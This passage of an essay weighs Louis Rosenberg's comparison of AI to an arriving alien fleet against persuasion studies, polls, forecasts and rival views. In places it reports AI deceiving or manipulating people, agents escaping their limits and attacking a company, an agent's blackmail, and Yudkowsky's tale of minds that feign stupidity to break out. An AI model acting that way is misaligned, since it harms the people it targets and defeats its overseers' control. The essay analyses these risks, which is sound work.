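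The AI could also change what people did. It persuaded participants to give Save the Children an extra 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. But when researchers contacted people from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

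The closest test of the AI salesperson is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers let 2,012 people choose an e-book and secretly made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". When an ordinary search engine moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chatbot only showed them first, 26.8% did, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% did.

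Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Clear "Sponsored" labels and a warning reduced its success rate only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance, which weakens the case for the disclosure rules Rosenberg wants. When the chatbot had to hide its intentions, it was less persuasive, at 40.7%, but people were even worse at spotting the sponsored books. The stakes were very low, though, since most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen.

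These experiments show that Rosenberg, who raised the concern early, was right to worry about AI salespeople. They don't show that an AI could persuade humanity to submit to it. A shift of 13 points that shrinks to two is useful in a close election but is far from control. None of these studies tested what happens when people talk to the same assistant every day for years, which is the main uncertainty. An AI seeking power might also need to persuade only a few people, such as the staff who decide whether it is safe.

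### Whether people still fear AI too little

Rosenberg's claim about fear was easier to defend when he wrote the book. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

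Other polls found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May.

Rosenberg could reply that people still don't fear AI in the "visceral, stomach turning way" that they would fear an alien fleet. He may be right, since these polls measure opinions about pace and policy, not dread. Much of the worry is also about work rather than a rival species. Seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who fears for his job because he pictures self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. People also keep using the technology. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults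 use chatbots daily.

Rosenberg has only imagined how people would react to an alien fleet. A fair test would take a random sample, tell half that alien ships were ten years away and the other half that a superintelligence was, and ask both groups the same questions. I expect the ships would frighten people more. That would be a mistake only if an AI built here really were more dangerous than the aliens, and people have a decent reason to be more afraid of something they cannot train, test or delay.

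### The dispute over "AI denialism"

In a late 2025 essay for Big Think, which the forum user C C (2025) excerpted in *The rise of AI denialism*, Rosenberg offers a psychological explanation for why people don't take AI seriously enough. He argues that the public believes AI is stalling and its output is "slop" because society is entering denial, the first stage of grief, as people may soon lose "cognitive supremacy" to machines. In a related essay for VentureBeat, he traces the change in mood to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in summer 2025, which he thinks casual users judged by its surface flaws.

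Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow at the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, replied in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published by Mind Matters. He objects that Rosenberg names no denialists and conflates denialism with denial. Denialism means rejecting established facts, for example by claiming that AI systems never improve, whereas denial is an ordinary reaction to unpleasant news. Stevens thinks the label doesn't answer the critics' arguments and "poisons the well" by turning readers against the critics in advance.

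Stevens is right. Even if grief explained why someone believed that AI was stalling, it wouldn't show that they were wrong. Rosenberg would do better to point out that AI has kept improving quickly. Yascha Mounk also uses the label, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, for news coverage that dismisses chatbots as incompetent.

The polls also cast doubt on Rosenberg's description of the public. In March 2026, a slight majority told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which they would be unlikely to say if they thought it had stalled. Some people surely dismiss AI, but the typical American seems worried by its progress.

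Rosenberg's attack on the doubters is consistent with his taking the side against AI in a debate, Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI* (2026). If AI were a bubble about to burst, there would be little reason to fear its arrival.

### Rosenberg's arrival dates

Rosenberg has given several dates for the arrival, some as his own forecasts and others as the views of unnamed experts.

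| When he gave the date | What would arrive | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, by his own later account | Superintelligence, with sentience "soon thereafter" | By 2030 |
| Undated early guest post | The first sentient AI | Within 50 years according to many experts, 20 according to others |
| 2020 book, as he paraphrased it in 2023 | A conscious intelligence far beyond human level | Within 20 years according to many, longer according to others |
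| May 2022 | The first AGI | Within 30 years according to some experts, far sooner according to others |
| November 2023 | AI that is both superintelligent and sentient | Probably by 2040 |

Rosenberg wrote the guest post in *The Rise of the Human Hive Mind*. His dates are hard to compare because they refer to different milestones. A superintelligence would count as an AGI, so anyone who expected one by 2030 should have expected AGI by then too. In October 2023, Rosenberg recalled his forecast for 2030 and said he was only more worried that the milestones were approaching. A month later, he gave 2040 for superintelligence and sentience together, which allows superintelligence to come first but is more cautious than "soon thereafter".

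Rosenberg says critics of his 2016 forecast thought he was wrong by a few decades. At the end of 2026, a forecast of 2030 looks much more reasonable than it did in 2016. AI systems already outperform specialists at some demanding intellectual work, and AGI is close enough that an estimate of 30 years looks far too long. But no system yet exceeds people at nearly everything, as a superintelligence would.

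The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build a superintelligence, because nobody knows how and larger language models won't be enough. Rosenberg agrees that larger models won't be enough but expects researchers to find the missing designs by 2040. His forecast also includes sentience, which will be difficult to check even then because there is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences.

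## What the alien comparison is used for, and the case against it

Rosenberg compares AI to an alien arrival because he wants people to prepare for it quickly. In Big Think, he suggests that people "might prepare with more urgency" if they pictured AGI as a fleet of ships due in 20 or 30 years. To prepare, he would outlaw manipulative AI, keep humans in charge of critical decisions, ban research towards sentient AI, and put more effort into AI that makes people smarter instead of replacing them.

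### Rosenberg's proposals

The case for a law against manipulative AI hardly depends on the alien comparison. Rosenberg admits that companies currently use such systems for "AI advertising instead of world domination", and a chatbot that talks a pensioner into a useless insurance policy does harm even if no superintelligence ever arrives. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and the ban has applied since February 2025. Rosenberg wants a broader ban, which would also cover a chatbot that steers someone towards a sponsored e-book, even though this probably doesn't cause significant harm.

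The same Act provides for human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, including the safety of power and water supplies. In his 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, Rosenberg asks for humans in the loop "for all critical decisions and vital infrastructure". But he worries most about AI that can talk people into things. If he is right, the first person the AI would try to persuade is the engineer who has to approve its decisions. The engineer would need enough time to refuse and a source of information other than the AI.

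The proposed ban on research towards sentience fits badly with Rosenberg's claim in Big Think, 21 months earlier, that people can't prevent AI from getting more powerful, "as no innovation has ever been contained". If that were true, a ban on sentient AI would fail too.

Rosenberg's sentence isn't quite true. The historian Niall Ferguson (2023), in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, discusses two precedents. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union refused and an arms race followed, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty later limited the number of countries with the bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviets continued their research anyway. Ferguson thinks a complete freeze on AI research is about as likely to succeed as the 1946 plan was. Still, even partial success is more than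 Rosenberg's sentence allows. Human cloning is a clearer case. Many countries ban it, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby, although Dolly the sheep was born in 1996.

Rosenberg could reply that he meant AI in general, and that people can still block the development of one kind. That is reasonable, but sentient AI is a bad kind to choose. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but they have no such test for sentience, which might also emerge by accident.

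The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would instead outlaw superintelligence itself, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. The danger comes from a system's abilities, which are hard to measure but easier to measure than its experiences.

Rosenberg's remaining proposal is AI that enhances human intelligence, which he writes has been his focus for eight years. His company, Unanimous AI, sells software for this purpose. His main evidence in Big Think is a study with Stanford's medical school, which he says connected small groups of doctors into "super-experts" who made significantly fewer errors, though he gives no figures. He appears to mean a 2018 study in which eight radiologists used the company's software to judge together whether 50 chest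 X-rays showed pneumonia. The group made about a third fewer errors than the radiologists did individually and was 22% more accurate than a Stanford AI program.

This result is promising, but the study was small and Rosenberg co-wrote it. Almost any sensible way of pooling eight opinions will beat one opinion, so a comparison with a simple vote matters more than one with a lone doctor. In a 2019 follow-up, radiologists using the software did best when combined with an AI program, which fits Rosenberg's view that AI should assist people.

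But helping eight doctors read X-rays better does not stop a laboratory elsewhere from building a superintelligence. Rosenberg may well believe his warning, but he also gains if people see other companies' AI as an invasion and his own as the defence.

### Others who have compared AI to aliens

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, used the comparison in *That Alien Message* (2008), eight years before Rosenberg wrote about an alien arriving with a Go board. Yudkowsky puts humans in the AI's position. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars start to change brightness, one every second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After about a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which they work out to be a kind of picture. The next picture comes ten years later. From the first few pictures, physicists infer most of the laws of the senders' universe.

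Millennia later, humans realise that the senders are not very bright and are trying to teach them the word "rock". The humans pretend to be stupid too. They persuade the senders to give them internet access, then trick someone there into mixing the contents of vials that arrive by post. The mixture builds tiny machines, which build better ones. All this takes half a billion years for the humans but three days for the senders, so the humans live about sixty billion times as fast.

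Yudkowsky's moral is that a mind can learn far more from a little data than people expect. This counts against Rosenberg's view that an AI built here would be more dangerous than alien visitors because it has studied people in advance. Yudkowsky's humans know nothing about the senders at the start and outwit them anyway. If he is right, a head start in knowledge matters little once the gap in speed and intelligence is large enough, and visitors from space could be as dangerous as an AI built here. But his story favors the humans, who have half a billion years to think and whose opponents never suspect them.

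An earlier version of the fleet comparison also appeared in *The Independent* in 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues asked what people would do if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. They complained that people were treating AI as if the right answer to the aliens were to leave the lights on. Russell retold the scenario as a joke in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where the aliens email the United Nations to say that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an out-of-office reply.

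Russell concludes that people should build a different kind of machine, one that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from how they behave. Such a machine would have a reason to let someone switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch probably has information that the machine lacks. Russell's plan therefore depends on a machine that studies people, which Rosenberg treats as a threat.

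Ferguson takes the alien comparison from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilisations must destroy one another because none can trust the others. He calls language models "inhuman intelligence" that people have trained to sound human. By the end of his essay, however, the danger he describes is people using the models to fill politics with fakes until society tears itself apart. People could do that with a tool that had no purposes of its own, so comparing the models to Liu's invaders adds little except alarm.

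OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also makes the comparison in *An Alien Mind* (2026), but he means something more exact by it than Rosenberg does. He writes that the intelligence of AI systems is "not directly comparable to human intelligence" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that an AI can therefore become very dangerous by surpassing people in enough ways, even if it is still worse than them in others, and that its capability becomes harder to judge. His argument doesn't assume that AI is sentient or has a will to survive. Pachocki wants international coordination and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling as needed. He also hopes that automated researchers will do much of the work on alignment.

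Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, also wants companies to slow down, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). He likened superintelligence to inviting an alien species to Earth, according to a report in the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran, *'ਅਸੀਂ ਕਿਸੇ ਐਲੀਅਨ ਨੂੰ ਸੱਦਾ ਦੇ ਰਹੇ ਹਾਂ'!* (2026). The thought of a mind that people don't fully understand frightened him even without a particular disaster in view. BookLife's reviewer had criticised *Arrival Mind* for never specifying what could go wrong. Coxon's remark is a fair defence of the book as an expression of fear, but it is less useful to a government that has to decide what to forbid.

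A month later, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told *The Guardian* that "we're creating alien beings" and that we have only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). On the same day, Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for a global body to write containment rules for models with hacking abilities and record breaches. They want developers to keep a model from breaking out of its limits, which may be achievable even if Rosenberg's pessimism about stopping the whole technology is right.

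There is no sign that Rosenberg influenced any of these people. People were already using the comparison before he took it up, and it is easy to think of independently.

### Large models as a cultural technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues think it is a mistake to see these systems as minds. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they argue that a large model is a new way for people to use what other people have learned, as print and libraries are. They also compare it to a market, where a price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and nobody thinks a price has desires. They think the important questions are who gains from the technology and what institutions should develop around it, as editors did around print.

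Farrell and another of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, had already written about an image similar to Rosenberg's alien in a "friendly-looking shell" in *The Economist* in 2023. AI researchers joke that a chatbot is a shoggoth, a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, in a smiley-face mask. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, because markets and bureaucracies are also vast and inhuman.

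Rosenberg could accept this account of where the models come from and still object that AI agents, unlike a library, act by themselves. Constantin (2026) writes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Constantin also mentions, in the report on Hinton, that agents that escaped OpenAI's limits attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Fortune (2026) reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

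Farrell and Gopnik's view is useful for explaining an agent's habits, such as the blackmail that one agent probably picked up from science fiction. It is less useful for predicting what an agent will do once it has access to a company's email account. Their comparison with markets also supports Rosenberg more than they might like, because a market can ruin people without any intent to harm them.

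### Whether people will set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object to the idea that AI will arrive on a particular day, as a spaceship would. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital, for example, may take years to change how it handles its records. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

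This is a good argument about the economy, but it is weaker as an argument about a hostile AI, which would not have to wait for every hospital to adopt it and might need access to only a few important systems. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. If it did, a single company could produce an enormous jump in ability before most organisations had adjusted to the previous model.

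The two sides disagree less about what to do. Kapoor and colleagues call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and Rosenberg's advice not to become too reliant on AI also concerns resilience. For example, a town that can run its waterworks by hand is safer from both a rogue superintelligence and an ordinary software fault.

### Whether the arrival is inevitable

Rosenberg writes in Big Think that "whether we prepare or not, the aliens are coming." O'Sullivan (2025) objects to this kind of talk in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticising technology "prophets" who present a godlike superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Such talk draws attention away from the choices companies make. People on Earth would have no part in launching an alien fleet, but they decide whether to supply the investment,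 chips and large amounts of electricity that a superintelligence built here would need.

The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us"; 虎嗅网, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Pachocki. It rejects his claim that AI is grown and not designed, because people choose the data and the training objective and can stop the training. On this view, describing AI as something that grew shifts responsibility away from its makers.

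The commentary also treats the fear as a Western habit, with examples from *Jekyll and Hyde* to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. It contrasts these with a story from the ancient Chinese text *Liezi*, in which the craftsman Yan Shi makes a lifelike puppet and then takes it apart. The commentary is not neutral, since it argues that a slowdown would keep China permanently behind.

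The point about responsibility is right, but the point about control doesn't follow from it. A dog breeder can choose the parents, the food and the training and still end up with a dog that bites, even though the breeder is to blame. Yan Shi could also open up his puppet and show what every part did, and nobody can yet do that with a large model.

Rosenberg only partly fits O'Sullivan's description. He says plainly that corporations and universities will build the alien, and he wants outside limits on their research. But he also presents its arrival as unavoidable and sells a technology he recommends in response.

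### Whether metaphors change people's minds

Rosenberg says the alien comparison is the most effective way he has found to convey the risks. This is his impression from years of giving talks, and research on metaphors gives only mixed support to the idea behind it.

In a 2011 experiment, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about crime in a city. When the report called crime a "beast", a little over 70% of readers proposed more policing and punishment. When it called crime a "virus", about 55% did. But Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect in four similar experiments in 2014.

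Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) told some people that a chatbot was like a toddler, for example, and others that it was like a trained professional, then had them use it to plan a trip. Only the metaphor differed, but people who expected less competence liked the chatbot more afterwards. So a metaphor can change how people judge an AI, but this experiment was about satisfaction with a product, not fear or policy.

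Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) came closer to Rosenberg's subject, with experiments on 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Reading about existential risks from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This helps Rosenberg's case, since critics often say that talk of doom distracts people from existing problems. None of these experiments compared an alien with another metaphor for AI, so they can't confirm that the alien metaphor is the most effective.

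### How readers took up the essays

There are few recorded responses to Rosenberg's essays outside the book reviews. Outlook India gave the Big Think essay one paragraph, which repeats his comparison and quotes his line about flying saucers without assessing either. When C C posted Rosenberg's later essay on denialism to a forum, the discussion there was about the public mood, not aliens.

The blogger Huffman was undecided about whether computers could match human intelligence. He thought it mattered whether an AI wanted to preserve itself and gained power over the physical world, not whether it was like a human. This is a better objection than most of the reviewers made, because it separates the danger of AI from its strangeness, which Rosenberg discusses at length.

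Huffman also joked that a computer's attention span is no longer than its power cord. Several of his readers answered that an AI would protect the cord. Another reader was sceptical of the whole idea, called AI a set of tools, and was more afraid of people using algorithms to decide what other people are allowed to do.
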